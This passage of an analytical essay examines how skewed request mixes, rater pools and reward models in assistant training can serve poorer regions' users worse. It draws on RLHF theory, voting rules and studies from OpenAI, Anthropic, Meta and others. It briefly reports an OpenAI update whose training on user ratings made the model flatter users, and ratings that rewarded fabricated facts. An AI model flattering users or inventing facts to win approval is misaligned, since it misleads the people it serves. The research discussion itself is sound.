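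OpenAI placed only part of the blame on the ratings. The update also changed how the model used memory and recent data, and the company's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened its main reward signal. Its account is good evidence that ratings can pull a model away from what benefits users, but it doesn't measure how much they did so in this case.

Users' reactions also helped the update pass its tests. OpenAI tried the new model on a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Some of its expert testers reported that the model felt slightly off, but the company gave more weight to the users' reactions. The user trial could hardly have caught the flattery, because people who enjoy it in training data will also enjoy it in a trial.

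In its account, OpenAI doesn't say which countries or languages the ratings came from. If every rating counted equally and people everywhere rated answers about equally often, countries with more use would have had more influence. But how often people rate answers may vary by country, and so may their reasons for doing it. If people in one country mostly click to complain and people in another to say thanks, the same answer would get worse ratings in the first.

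In this episode, a change in what people asked for also changed the company's goals. OpenAI wrote that people had started using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, more than it had seen a year earlier, and that it would give such use more attention in its safety work. The Indian, Nigerian, Brazilian and Pakistani chat histories also became more personal over time, but OpenAI does not say whose conversations it had noticed.

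### Written standards

Companies also write down what they want from their models, which lets them overrule the ratings. Anthropic's constitution for Claude says that helpfulness does not mean "naive instruction-following or pleasing the user". Askell and colleagues want Claude to work out what would serve the person's deeper interests, without being paternalistic. They accept reliance on Claude if the person would endorse it on reflection. Someone who asks for code may not want to learn how to write it, for example, but someone who has said they want to improve might not endorse relying on Claude.

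This distinction matters for schoolwork, which makes up a larger share of use in poorer countries. A student might give a thumbs-up to a finished essay and then fail an exam for lack of practice. Under the constitution, Claude should consider both outcomes, but it has to infer from the conversation whether the student wants to learn. A model trained on many requests for code and few from students preparing for a national exam may misjudge what the student wants, though nobody appears to have tested this directly.

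The constitution also treats unnecessary caution as a real drawback. It describes most of Claude's work as everyday tasks "such as coding, writing, and analysis", which fits Claude's technical user base. Businesses that build products on Claude can change many of its default behaviours, so a Kenyan tutoring company could tell Claude to give hints instead of full solutions. People who use Claude directly would have to ask for this themselves.

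OpenAI's equivalent document is the Model Spec. According to *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), models should follow instructions from OpenAI, developers and users, and defer to the higher authority when those instructions conflict. OpenAI aims to benefit humanity but does not want models to pursue that goal on their own judgement. Compared with Anthropic's constitution, the Spec therefore bases helpfulness more on what people have asked for and less on the model's view of what would be good for them. Both companies tell their models not to flatter users.

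When instructions don't specify things such as tone, format or level of detail, the Model Spec supplies defaults, which OpenAI describes as the assistant's "best guess". An earlier OpenAI post explains that users and developers can override most of the Spec's guidelines. This does a lot to keep one country's habits from becoming everyone's, but it works best for people who know what to change. Someone who doesn't realise that an answer assumes American tenancy law, for example, won't think to ask for a different one.

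Users' requests affect the Model Spec only indirectly. Dozens of OpenAI employees have written parts of it, and the company lists four common reasons for revising it: public feedback, problems found inside the company, changes in policy, and new products or abilities. A complaint from a user in Lagos could lead to a revision, but none of the four reasons involves counting what people in different countries ask for.

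OpenAI also tests models against the Spec, using a small set of scenarios that cover as many of its statements as possible. A good score means the model follows the Spec. It doesn't show how well the model handles the most common requests in any country, because the scenarios represent the Spec's rules, not ChatGPT's users.

### Tests built on one economy

Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025), in *GDPval*, built a test for OpenAI around the United States economy instead of users' requests. This avoids one problem with conversation logs, since the test can include tasks that nobody has tried with an assistant.

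Researchers first picked the nine sectors that each produced more than 5% of US GDP. Within each sector, they looked for the five occupations with the highest total earnings among those that were "predominantly digital", meaning that at least 60% of the work, weighted by importance and frequency, could be done on a computer. This gave 44 occupations. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work. Their former employers included Goldman Sachs, the US Department of Justice and Walgreens, along with a few foreign organisations such as the BBC and Samsung. For a public set of 220 tasks, other experts compared models' work with a professional's without being told which was which. These experts agreed with one another 71% of the time.

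Applying the same procedure to a low-income country would usually add agriculture to the test, because the sector would pass the 5% threshold, which it does not in the United States. But the digital rule would still exclude farmers. Suppose the country has two million farmers earning $1,000 a year and 50,000 accountants earning $8,000. The farmers earn $2 billion in total and the accountants $400 million, yet only the accountants would be kept. The agricultural tasks would come from office jobs, such as assessing loans for a farming cooperative or preparing a tea exporter's customs documents. The accountants' tasks would also change, because they would involve local tax law and forms.

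The digital rule selects by occupation, so it excludes farming, which is mostly physical work. This also removes ordinary requests to an assistant, such as a farmer's question about a diseased maize plant. The rule removes American plumbers' questions too, but the loss is greater where more people do physical work. A GDP-based test also leaves out personal requests and coursework, which nobody pays students to do. Such a test would therefore miss many of the requests that people send in any country.

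Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge that GDPval leaves out physical work and tasks that depend on unwritten knowledge, among other limits. They gave models the full context of each task and found that performance fell when they supplied less. People who use an assistant often don't mention their country or the rules they work under, so a good score on GDPval is weak evidence that a model will perform well when such facts are missing.

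*Joules-to-GDP* (2026) introduces GDPWorks, a newer collection that adds 83 tasks and 36 occupations, including environmental scientists and purchasing managers. The paper notes that the added tasks do not follow sectors' shares of GDP. The occupations still come from O\*NET, the US government's database, so the collection covers more American jobs but does not represent another country's economy.

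### What companies don't disclose

Outsiders don't know what mix of requests today's leading commercial assistants train on, so they can't tell whether Nigerian coursework makes up 5% of those requests or almost none. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale describe "little transparency" about how providers align their models with people's preferences. OpenAI publishes statistics about what people ask ChatGPT, and its account of the failed update lists several kinds of reward, but it doesn't disclose how they were weighted or where the training requests came from. OpenAI deliberately leaves the training recipe out of the Model Spec, because methods can change while the intended behaviour stays the same.

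OpenAI trained on customers' requests in 2022 and used ChatGPT users' ratings in 2025. It also lets users opt out of having their messages used for training, which implies that it may use the messages of those who don't. The training mix may resemble the mix of current use, but this is only an inference. The two would be similar if a company sampled its logs at random, but Tülu 3 shows that developers may choose a very different mix to improve test scores. A company might even give extra weight to requests from countries with little use, and nobody outside the company would know.

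In one documented example of balancing, Meta balanced the judges more than the requests. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, collected 233,319 comparisons from people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, and balanced the participants in each country by age, gender and ethnicity. This group is much broader than the judges of 2022, but it includes no African or low-income country. Meta released the data for anyone to use, but this does not show that Meta trains its own assistant on the data.

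Zhang and colleagues also found that a balanced group of judges isn't enough if the answers they choose from are too similar. For example, some people who write about struggling with a loss would want an answer that draws on their faith, while others would want a secular one. If all the answers are secular, a religious judge can only pick the least unsuitable one.

The researchers tested this with 21 models, using everyday requests and sets of four answers. They classified the answers with categories from the World Values Survey, a long-running international study of people's beliefs. When they generated answers in the usual way, only 15% of the sets, on average, contained one that leaned towards traditional or religious values. When they asked a model for four answers representing "diverse values", the share rose to 60%. These figures are approximate because another model classified the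 answers, and it mislabelled 9% to 20% of answers whose correct labels were known. The difference is still large, and it comes from a one-line instruction that names no country or religion. The method works because models can already write a religious condolence but seldom do so by default. It would not help with a Malawian exam board's marking rules if the model had never learned them.

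## When does a skewed mix of requests teach the wrong goal?

A company that trains an assistant on requests in the proportions it receives them is roughly maximising the average quality of its answers, so each population counts in proportion to its share of requests. A skewed mix doesn't by itself make this goal wrong for smaller populations, but the goal does become wrong when the model learns rare requests badly or never sees them, when people who type the same words need different answers, or when the people judging the answers want something different from the people who asked.

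### Average quality as a formula

The goal can be written as

$$J(\pi)=\sum_g w_g\sum_x p_g(x)\sum_y \pi(y\mid x)\,u_g(x,y)$$

Here $g$ is a population, such as the users in one country, $x$ is a request and $y$ is an answer. The weight $w_g$ is the population's share of all requests. Its request mix is $p_g$, where $p_g(x)$ is the share of its own requests that are $x$. The model's behaviour is $\pi$, which gives answer $y$ to request $x$ with probability $\pi(y\mid x)$. The value $u_g(x,y)$ is the average worth of that answer to the people in population $g$ who send the request, from 0 for useless to 1 for ideal. The sums run over all populations, requests and answers, and the total, $J$, is the average worth of an answer.

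Real training only approximates this formula, because it uses a reward model's scores in place of $u_g$, which nobody can observe directly. But the formula still separates which requests the model learns to serve (the $w$ and $p$ terms) from what counts as a good answer to them ($u$).

The model answers one request at a time, so what matters for a given request is who sends it. The share of its senders who belong to population $g$ is

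$$q_g(x)=\frac{w_g\,p_g(x)}{\sum_h w_h\,p_h(x)}$$

where $h$ runs over all the populations. Take again the two invented countries of which one sends 95% of requests, a tenth of them coursework, and the other sends 5%, mostly coursework (60%). The smaller country supplies 24% of all coursework requests but only about 2% of everything else. Its users therefore have more influence over how the model answers coursework than their 5% suggests, and less over the rest.

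### When the shares do no harm

Suppose only Malawian students send a particular chemistry question. The best answer is whatever is best for them, whether the question makes up a tenth of the training requests or a millionth. The same is true if many populations send it and one answer is best for all of them. Rare requests add little to $J$, but answering them badly doesn't increase it, as long as a good answer to one request doesn't make the answers to others worse.

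A model can learn the right goal from a skewed mix of requests only if it can tell the requests apart and has the capacity to learn them all. Suppose 95% of requests need a 100-word answer and 5% need 500 words, and the penalty for a wrong length grows with the square of the error. A model that could learn only one length would do best at 120 words, or at 140 if the share of long requests doubled. A model that can recognise both kinds of request and learn a length for each would write 100 words for one and 500 for the other, whatever their shares.

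*Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) makes this assumption explicit by analysing RLHF one request at a time, as if the model could give the best answer to each. It sets aside how the model learns from similar requests. *When is Importance Weighting Correction Needed for Covariate Shift Adaptation?* (2023) explains a matching result from statistics for simpler prediction problems. A change in the mix of examples needs no correction if the true rule is among those the model can represent. If it isn't, the model must make errors somewhere, and the weights given to the examples affect where those errors fall.

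In *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, Byrd and Lipton (2018) trained a neural network to tell cats from dogs, counting mistakes on one animal up to 256 times as much as mistakes on the other. Early in training, this weighting changed how often the network answered "dog". After enough passes through the pictures, the effect almost disappeared, because the network could fit every training example and no longer had to trade mistakes on one animal against mistakes on the other. Some of the effect returned when they added a common penalty that keeps a network's internal numbers small.

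The experiment only partly supports the harmless case. The network was trained on 5,000 pictures of each animal, even when one animal's pictures were given little weight. In a real training set, a rare request has few examples, and giving them more weight doesn't add new ones.

### Rare and missing requests

The first way a skewed mix of requests can do harm is by leaving the model with poor knowledge of rare topics. In *Predictable Confabulations*, Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026) asked 38 models for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics and scored the references on whether they were real, accurate and relevant. DeepSeek V4 Pro, one of the largest models, scored 0.90 on climate change, which has about 1.2 million publications, and 0.43 on preventing school dropout in rural areas, which has 32. The researchers estimate that closing this gap through size alone would take a model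 with about 50 trillion parameters, roughly 30 times as many as DeepSeek V4 Pro has.

The study's fitted formula is more encouraging about ordinary degrees of rarity, since it implies that a model ten times as large can make up for a topic being about 1,600 times rarer. The study measured how much people have published on a topic, not how often users ask about it, so its results apply more to the text a model first learned from than to the requests in post-training. Where a subject is rare in both, adding requests would help only if they came with answers containing the missing knowledge.

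Some requests never appear in the data. If nurses have stopped asking in Hausa, $J$ is the same whether the model would answer their Hausa requests well or badly. How well it would answer them then depends on what carries over from other training. Reweighting the existing data can't fix this, because the data contains none of these requests.

A similar problem arises when the training data lacks some kinds of answers, as when all the condolences were secular. Zhang and colleagues surveyed 15,000 people in five countries and found that models' English answers matched the values of only 41% of respondents. They then tried four standard methods of teaching models to give answers that reflect traditional values or a concern with security. All four worked poorly when the training data consisted of ordinary model answers, even from 21 different models, and much better when it consisted of deliberately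 varied answers from a single model.

### One request that needs two answers

Hidden context makes the shares matter even if the model has unlimited room and data. Suppose two groups send the same request to balance a chemical equation. People in group 1 only want to check a result, while those in group 2 are students whose exam gives marks for working. Answer A is the balanced equation alone, and answer B explains each step:

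| | Worth to group 1 | Worth to group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Answer A (result only) | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| Answer B (full working) | 0.7 | 0.9 |

If the model can't tell the groups apart, it must give both the same answer. When group 1 sends 80% of the requests, A is worth $0.8\times1.0+0.2\times0.2=0.84$ on average and B is worth 0.74, so training for the highest average teaches the model to give A. The students then get an answer worth 0.2 to them instead of one worth 0.9. The two averages are equal when group 1 sends 70% of the requests, and below that B has the higher average. At 60/40, A averages 0.68 and B averages 0.78.

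The right answer depends entirely on who uses the product. A company could serve group 2 badly without making a training mistake, because group 1 started using the product first. Whether that makes the target mis-specified depends on whom the company means to serve, which the formula takes as given.

The example assumes that 0.2 for a student and 1.0 for someone checking a result are on the same scale, and such comparisons between people are hard to justify exactly. It also assumes that there are only two possible answers. A reply that gives the result first and the working below it might be worth 0.95 to group 1 and 0.85 to group 2, which would beat both A and B at 80/20 and at 60/40. Many apparent conflicts between users can probably be resolved this way. It works less well when there are many possible situations, as with tax rules in every country, because the model must choose which to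 include. Mor-Lan and colleagues found that instruction training led models to list more possible answers, which made them treat countries sharing a language more evenly, but the answer they added was often the American one.

### Why votes can choose the wrong answer

RLHF learns from choices between pairs of answers, and a choice doesn't directly show how strongly the judge prefers one answer to the other. With a 60/40 split, B has the higher average value, but A gets 60% of the votes if everyone votes for the answer they prefer.

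Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, worked out what a reward model learns in such cases. They use "hidden context" broadly, for anything that affects a judgement but isn't given to the reward model, including who the judge is. They proved that the reward model then ranks answers by their Borda count, after a voting rule in which a candidate scores for every rival that a voter ranks lower. For an answer $a$, it is

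$$BC(a)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_b P(a\text{ beats }b)$$

where $n$ is the number of possible answers and $P(a\text{ beats }b)$ is the probability that a randomly chosen judge prefers $a$ to $b$. The proof assumes unlimited data, equally frequent comparisons of every pair, and a reward model flexible enough to give each answer any score.

With only two answers, the Borda count gives the same result as a majority vote, so A wins whenever group 1 supplies more than half the votes. When group 1's share is between 50% and 70%, the reward model therefore gives a higher score to the answer with the lower average worth. Siththaranjan and colleagues give the hypothetical example of a chatbot that advises American students on college admissions. If most of its users come from wealthy families, those users will tend to prefer answers that leave out the Pell Grant, a federal grant for low-income students. The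 chatbot then learns to mention the grant less, which saves the majority a little reading but may leave poorer students without the information they need to afford college.

The Borda count scores an answer by its rank, not by how much someone values it. An answer that someone prefers to 90% of the alternatives scores 0.9, whether that person mildly prefers it or urgently needs it. Minorities with strong needs lose most from this. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that ignoring intensity can also be a safeguard, because a system that gave full weight to intense preferences could end up serving a few extreme users.

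When more than two answers are compared, the one most judges prefer can lose, depending on what the other answers are. Suppose we add answer C, a less clear version of the full working that both groups like slightly less than B. At 60/40, A beats each rival in 60% of votes. B beats A in 40% and C in 100%, an average of 70%, so B now wins. If we instead add a less clear version of A, then A wins even when group 1 supplies only 40% of the votes, because its wins over its near-copy make up for its losses to B. So if a model mostly writes the kind of answer that the dominant market likes, the best of these can score highest even when most judges would prefer something else.

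*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) treats such reversals as a flaw because the answer a majority prefers can lose, and it argues for a different voting rule. But in the case with answer C, the reversal produced the better average. Following majorities more faithfully also wouldn't account for how strongly people prefer an answer, because A is the majority's choice at 60/40.

### How much can votes reveal?

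The same votes can arise whether A or B is better on average. Suppose A were worth 1.0 to group 1 and 0.7 to group 2, and B were worth 0.2 to group 1 and 0.9 to group 2. Group 1 would still vote for A and group 2 for B, but with a 60/40 split between the groups, A would now have a much higher average, 0.88 against 0.48. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that no method can always recover the ranking by average worth from such votes, even with unlimited data. They also found that ordinary preference learning recovers that ranking when, roughly, hidden context shifts the worth of every answer independently and by amounts drawn from the same distribution. Random differences in taste might come close to meeting this condition, but a student's need to see the working does not, because it raises the value of one particular kind of answer.

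Real judges are inconsistent, and this helps, because people make more mistakes when they care less. Gölz and colleagues describe each person's choices with the same formula that reward models use, but replace the gap in scores, $\Delta$, with $\beta(u_A-u_B)$. Here $u_A$ and $u_B$ are what the answers are worth to that person, and $\beta$ measures how reliably people choose the one worth more to them. Applying this to the chemistry example at 60/40 gives:

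| Reliability ($\beta$) | Votes for A |
|---|---|
| 1 | 47.7% |
| 5 | 50.2% |
| 10 | 57.2% |

With very inconsistent judges, B wins, as it should, because people in group 1 care less about the choice (a gap of 0.3 against 0.7) and their votes are closer to random. As judges become more consistent, their votes stop showing how much they care. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026) proposes recording how long people take to choose, which also indicates how strong their preferences are, and proves that under its model of decision-making this would recover the answer that is best on average.

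Gölz and colleagues calculated that if each judge makes one comparison and $\beta$ is 5, there are cases in which no method can guarantee more than about 40% of the achievable average. They also found that RLHF could do far worse than the best method when training has to keep the model close to its starting point, with losses growing exponentially in $\beta$. *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, by Oko, Ulichney and colleagues, traces the exponential loss to a mismatch between the answers judges compare and those the model would have written before RLHF. Without the mismatch, RLHF comes within a constant factor of the best possible guarantee. This later paper, which shares an author (Haghtalab) with the first, considerably weakens the case that RLHF fails simply because users disagree.

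These guarantees are for the worst case, and in the chemistry example choosing A at 60/40 loses only about 13%. They also concern the average across everyone, so at 80/20 a method that always found the best average would still choose A and leave the students with 0.2.

### Judges from another population

So far, each group has judged the answers to its own requests. If group 1 judges all the answers, the reward model learns what answers are worth to group 1, and A wins at any mix of requests, even if group 2 sends all of them. Collecting more requests from poorer countries therefore won't correct the goal if the judges can't recognise or don't share those users' needs.

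*Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models* (Oh, Deepak and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence of how much the judges' country matters. A general reward model was right 58.6% of the time, on average, when predicting which of two answers people in seven countries had preferred; guessing would give 50%. Further training on each country's own judgements raised the average to 62.1%. Mexico gained most, from 51.6% to 60.9%, while accuracy in South Africa fell from 64.1% to 61.8%.

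The average gain is modest, and some of it may come from training on this dataset's style of conversation rather than from national differences. The conversations were also mostly about controversial subjects, on which people may disagree more than on a subject like chemistry. Even the locally trained models got more than a third of choices wrong, so training on data from a person's country did not capture most of what determines their preferences.

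### When the assistant can learn the user's situation

Much of the conflict disappears if the assistant can identify each user's group. In the chemistry example, it can give A to group 1 and B to group 2, for an average of 0.98 when the groups are split 80/20 and 0.96 when they are split 60/40. Neither group loses anything, and the groups' shares no longer affect the answers.

Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, developed a training method that uses this kind of information, which assistants with user accounts often have in settings or saved memories. They tested it on people's ratings of four coffees, using one simulated comparison per person. With their method, the worst-served group got roughly 93% of the satisfaction it would have had from the single best choice for that group, compared with 78% under a method that ignored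 groups.

Small groups are harder to learn about. The main error term in Brodkey and colleagues' guarantee shrinks with the square root of the number of people sampled from a group, so the error bound for a group that makes up 1% of the data is about ten times the bound for the whole population. Learning traits that groups have in common can help. In an experiment with film reviews, *SharedRep-RLHF* (2025) used this approach to raise the average score of a minority supplying 1% of the data from 0.590 to 0.687.

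Brodkey and colleagues show that knowing a user's group doesn't improve the worst case if the group reveals nothing about what the user wants. For example, a user's country doesn't indicate whether they are a student or a chemist checking a result.

Even relevant information doesn't help if the model fails to use it. *LLMs Infer Cultural Context but Fail to Apply It When Responding* (Miao, Zhu and Shwartz, 2026) gave models conversations containing clues to the user's country, such as the name of a French shop, then asked about a temperature, distance or price in a picture. With one clue, the best model in each family named the country about 80% of the time, and with two it was nearly always right. But the models used that country's units much less often. Telling them to work out the user's background before answering closed most of the gap, though smaller models still struggled. Units are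 about the simplest local convention, so this is probably an easy test.

The assistant can also ask a question such as "Do you need the working?", which takes every user a little time and so lowers the average by $c$. At 80/20, asking changes the average from 0.84 to $0.98-c$, so it is worthwhile if $c$ is below 0.14. At 95/5, it is worthwhile only if $c$ is below 0.035, although each student gains just as much from it. Training for the usage-weighted average therefore discourages questions that would mainly help small groups. Saving information about the user avoids this, because the assistant then needs to ask only once.

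### Do larger models escape the problem?

Larger models have more capacity, so learning good answers to common requests is less likely to come at the expense of good answers to rare ones. But Byrd and Lipton's result doesn't apply directly to assistants, because the weights they gave training examples stopped mattering only after the network had fitted all its training data, whereas RLHF limits how far the model moves from its starting point. The share of each kind of request could still affect the result, even in a very large model. Only the companies that train the leading assistants could test this on them, by training the same model on different mixes of requests.

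Larger models also have a smaller gap in knowledge. Across all 24 topics, Smith and colleagues found almost no relationship between a topic's rarity and DeepSeek V4 Pro's score (rank correlation 0.02). The model's 0.43 on rural school dropout comes from a single topic and at most ten references, so it is weak evidence of a general problem with rare subjects. However, the test covered only scholarly references in English, and *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) concludes from a review of earlier work that failures on rare and cultural knowledge have persisted as models grew. An assistant that can search the web may not need to remember a fact that someone has published.

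Hidden context is different, because greater knowledge doesn't supply a fact that the user has left out. Among the open models that Mor-Lan and colleagues compared, larger ones leaned further towards American answers. When the researchers named the country, the most accurate models made fewer mistakes, but a larger share of those mistakes were American answers. Miao and colleagues found that larger models are better at using clues once they have them. The problem should therefore shrink where assistants remember their users or ask them for context, but it remains when someone opens a new account and types one line.

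Making a model more capable doesn't correct for unsuitable judges either. If every judge in the chemistry example belonged to group 1, a larger model would balance harder equations correctly but still wouldn't show the students the working.

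## Do assistants serve some regions' requests worse?

Assistants do answer some regions' requests worse, as they did with Nigerian questions about official statistics, but a poor answer can have different causes. The model may handle the language badly or lack the facts, or it may be able to write a better answer but not do so because its training rewarded something else. Only the last cause is a mis-specified training target. An assistant that can't follow a question in Wolof would fail its user even if the company knew exactly what Wolof speakers find useful. Most of the direct evidence concerns weak language skills, missing knowledge or missing context. The evidence that training rewards the wrong answers is less direct.

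### What assistant training did to early models

Ryan, Held and Yang (2024), in *Unintended Impacts of LLM Alignment on Global Representation*, compared models before and after assistant training to see who gained from it. They used nine small open models from two families, Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B.

To compare dialects of English, they took transcripts of a guessing game played by Americans, Indians and Nigerians. One player hints at a secret word without using certain forbidden words, and the model has to name it from the transcript. Before assistant training, the models were right only 5% to 8% of the time, with a gap of about one percentage point between dialects. When the Mistral models learned to imitate example answers, every group gained, but Americans gained most:

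| Model after training | Indian English | Nigerian English | American English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral SFT | +15.2 points | +20.3 points | +29.3 points |
| OpenChat | +20.3 points | +27.9 points | +36.3 points |

After the earlier training stage, the widest gap between dialects was 17.1 points. The later preference stage changed much less, so these results provide little evidence about whether the judges' tastes caused the gap. The gap was small at the start partly because a model that is right 8% of the time can't score 17 points lower on one dialect than on another, so training may have exposed an existing weakness. The secret word is the same whoever is playing, so the gap reflects the model's ability rather than a wrong idea of what is useful.

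The results for other languages were better. Ryan and colleagues gave the models two tests in nine languages. On multiple-choice reading comprehension, scores improved in most languages and never fell significantly. On the other test, which involves finding the answer to a question in a paragraph, two of the four chat models improved in most languages, but a third, Zephyr, got significantly worse in six. All four got worse in Bengali, by 0.8% to 12.7%.

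The training data probably explains much of this. Tülu 2's developers meant to train an English assistant, but 13.1% of its examples were in other languages, which apparently helped. Only 71 of about 1.3 million were in Bengali. Zephyr's examples were 99.9% English and included no Bengali. The *African Languages AI Safety Readiness Report* similarly suggests that models score poorly in African languages because little of the text they learn from is in those languages. Ryan and colleagues compared finished models that differed in many ways, so they could not isolate the effect of adding a few thousand Bengali examples.

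They also asked the models 245 survey questions on subjects such as politics and religion, and compared the answers with those of people in seven countries. Training moved the models towards American opinion relative to opinion in Jordan, China and Nigeria, but not relative to opinion in Germany, Australia or Brazil. Llama 2 agreed with Nigerians 2.5 points more than with Americans, while its chat version agreed with Americans 3.5 points more than with Nigerians. These shifts are modest, and a model can agree less with people's opinions without being less helpful to them. For example, a model whose answers about religion match American opinion can correct a Nigerian's CV just as well.

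### Do people vary more than the answers they get?

Zhang and colleagues at Meta compared what people want with what models write by surveying 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 everyday requests, such as one for travel recommendations, and chose among four answers to each. The researchers had prepared three of the answers, two leaning towards opposite values and one balanced. The fourth was what Llama 3.3 70B would normally write. The researchers used these choices to score each person on two scales, one from traditional to secular values and the other from concern with security to concern with self-expression.

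People's scores spread widely around the middle in every country, while the English answers of all 21 models fell almost entirely in the secular and self-expressive corner. The 41% match between models and people is the share of people who scored within the models' range.

The survey shows convincingly that models offer a narrow range of answers, but not that 59% of people find those answers unhelpful. The main analysis left out every occasion on which someone chose Llama's ordinary answer, so a person who usually preferred that answer was scored only on their remaining choices. It also counted someone whose choices leaned slightly too far towards tradition as unmatched, just like someone whose choices leaned much further.

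Americans varied widely too, and many fell outside the models' range, so these results don't show that models suit Americans and fail everyone else. The models' lean was weaker in French, Italian and Portuguese, and in Hindi some models moved towards traditional and security-minded answers. Because people within each country vary, a company that tuned its assistant to each country's average would still miss many people in every country.

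The researchers attribute the narrow range of answers to the models' defaults rather than a lack of knowledge. Their evidence supports this, since a one-line request for diverse values was enough to bring out the missing answers. The narrow range is therefore more likely than the dialect gap to come from training on the wrong target. But the survey tested only finished models, so it can't show which stage of training narrowed their answers.

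The Community Alignment dataset from this work is more useful for testing targets than the survey. It contains the choices of 3,603 people in the same five countries, and 66% of the comparisons are in languages other than English. At least ten people judged each of 2,582 requests. Researchers can use the dataset to check whether people disagree mainly between countries or within them, and whether a reward model predicts Brazilians' choices as well as Americans'.

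### Do regions want different things?

An earlier dataset, PRISM, covers more countries with fewer people. Its 1,500 participants, from 75 countries, described how an AI system should behave, and most of them then talked with some of 21 models and rated the answers. In their 2026 re-analysis of the descriptions, Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale found that 49% of participants asked for truthfulness, though participants meant different things by it. Warmth and support came next at 23%, followed by usefulness and politeness at 22% each.

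They then tested whether a person's region predicted what they asked for, after adjusting for characteristics such as age, gender, education and experience with AI. They highlight five regional differences:

| Region | Quality | Difference in share asking for it |
|---|---|---|
| Latin America | Truthfulness | −13.3 points |
| Sub-Saharan Africa | A range of viewpoints | −8.0 points |
| Central and Eastern Europe | Customisation | +8.7 points |
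| Nordic countries | Customisation | +19.2 points |
| Germanic Europe | Careful, critical thinking | +21.4 points |

This is weak evidence of regional differences. The researchers compared eight regions with the English-speaking countries on 13 qualities. That makes about 100 comparisons, and around five would look statistically significant by chance alone. They also used the same data to choose which groups to compare, which makes the results look more certain than they are. For these reasons, they call the analysis exploratory. The Nordic and Germanic results are the least likely to be flukes, but they concern rich parts of Europe.

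The Latin American difference could be anywhere from 3 to 23 points. People writing 40 words may leave out what they take for granted, so the difference doesn't necessarily mean that Latin Americans care less about truth. No region clearly differed from the English-speaking countries on usefulness, the quality closest to helpfulness. The estimate for sub-Saharan Africa was 9 points higher, but the data are compatible with anything from 2 points lower to 20 points higher. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale describe their coverage of the Global South as thin, with one African country, two South American ones and one unidentified country in Asia. PRISM therefore can't establish whether poorer regions want something different from an assistant.

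The ratings suggest some agreement about what makes a good answer. *Human Preferences for Constructive Interactions in Language Model Alignment* (Kyrychenko, Roozenbeek and colleagues, 2025) analysed 7,960 PRISM conversations and found that careful reasoning and nuance predicted high ratings better than anything else it measured. If software judged an answer 10 percentage points more likely to be reasoned and nuanced, the answer's odds of being the user's favourite rose by about 11%. (The paper reports 18%, but that is a tenth of the effect of going from 0% to 100%, which overstates the effect of a small change.) The study looked for differences by age, gender and ethnicity but not by country, and more than half of the conversations were deliberately about values or controversies, which isn't how most people use an assistant.

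People can also reward answers that differ from what they say they want. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale checked 50 PRISM conversations and found factual claims in 12 answers, nine of which contained at least one error. In two cases the user had chosen the answer with the most mistakes. But a user who knew a lot about Italian comics kept testing the model until it made something up. Ratings can therefore be a mis-specified target that trains a model to give wrong answers even when raters value truth, especially on subjects they can't check. Two cases can't show whether this affects some regions more than others.

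### Answers that match the schooling of the prompt

Anthropic had Claude estimate how many years of schooling a reader would need to understand each prompt and each answer in its November 2025 sample. The averages for prompts and answers had a correlation of 0.925 across 117 countries and 0.928 across 49 US states and Washington DC.

This result could mean that Claude serves people well by writing at a level they can follow, or that people who write simple prompts get less than Claude could give them. Anthropic leans towards the second reading. It writes that the result suggests "how humans prompt the AI determines how effective it can be", and that better-educated countries may be better placed to benefit from AI.

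The correlation could also arise if Claude didn't adapt to its users at all. Claude estimates that prompts and answers about software both need about 13.8 years of schooling, while those about everyday personal matters need just over nine. Suppose 60% of one country's requests are about software and 40% are about personal matters, while another country's are split 20% and 80%. Prompts and answers would both average about 12 years in the first country and about 10 in the second, even if Claude gave the same answer to everyone who asked the same question. Much of the correlation may therefore reflect what people ask about.

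Models probably do adapt somewhat to how a prompt is written, though. Kyrychenko and colleagues found that models tended to match a prompt's style, so that respectful prompts got more respectful answers and well-reasoned prompts got better-reasoned ones. This fits the worry that plainly worded questions get less careful answers, but here too the topic may explain some of the similarity between prompt and answer.

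Anthropic's other figures are mixed. In countries with more educated prompts, Claude judged itself successful less often, perhaps because people there brought harder tasks. Yet it estimated that it made people 12 times as fast on tasks whose prompts need a college education, compared with nine times for those that need only high school. None of these figures compares answers to the same question asked in plain and in sophisticated wording. An experiment could make that comparison and ask readers with the relevant schooling whether the plainer answer left out anything they needed. A shorter explanation of how a medicine works may suit its reader, but it is a worse answer if it leaves out the warning about doses.

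### Health workers' questions in Rwanda

Rutunda, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models for frontline healthcare support in low-resource settings*, studied the real needs of people who are mostly missing from conversation logs. They asked 101 community health workers in four districts of Rwanda to record questions in Kinyarwanda, the national language, based on typical patients. They collected 5,609 usable questions, more than a thousand of them about malaria. Rwandan doctors, nurses and five models answered the questions, and experts rated a random sample of the answers on 11 criteria, including understanding of the local context.

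In English, Google's Gemini-2 and OpenAI's GPT-4o averaged 4.56 and 4.53 out of 5. All five models scored higher than the local clinicians, Gemini-2 by an average of 0.83 points. On a separate set of 105 questions in Kinyarwanda, four of the models scored 0.15 points lower than in English but still did better than the clinicians. The fifth, the medical model Meditron, produced unusable answers. These were already older models when the study appeared, so current ones may well do better.

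This is strong evidence that assistants can be useful for such requests, but the test was easier than ordinary use in one important respect. The researchers had trained the health workers to state the patient's age, symptoms and history, and nurses threw out 1,534 of the original 7,143 recordings, partly for lacking information. The remaining questions therefore left out much less of the context the models needed than ordinary requests do. A health worker who types "child has fever, what now?" may get a much less useful reply.

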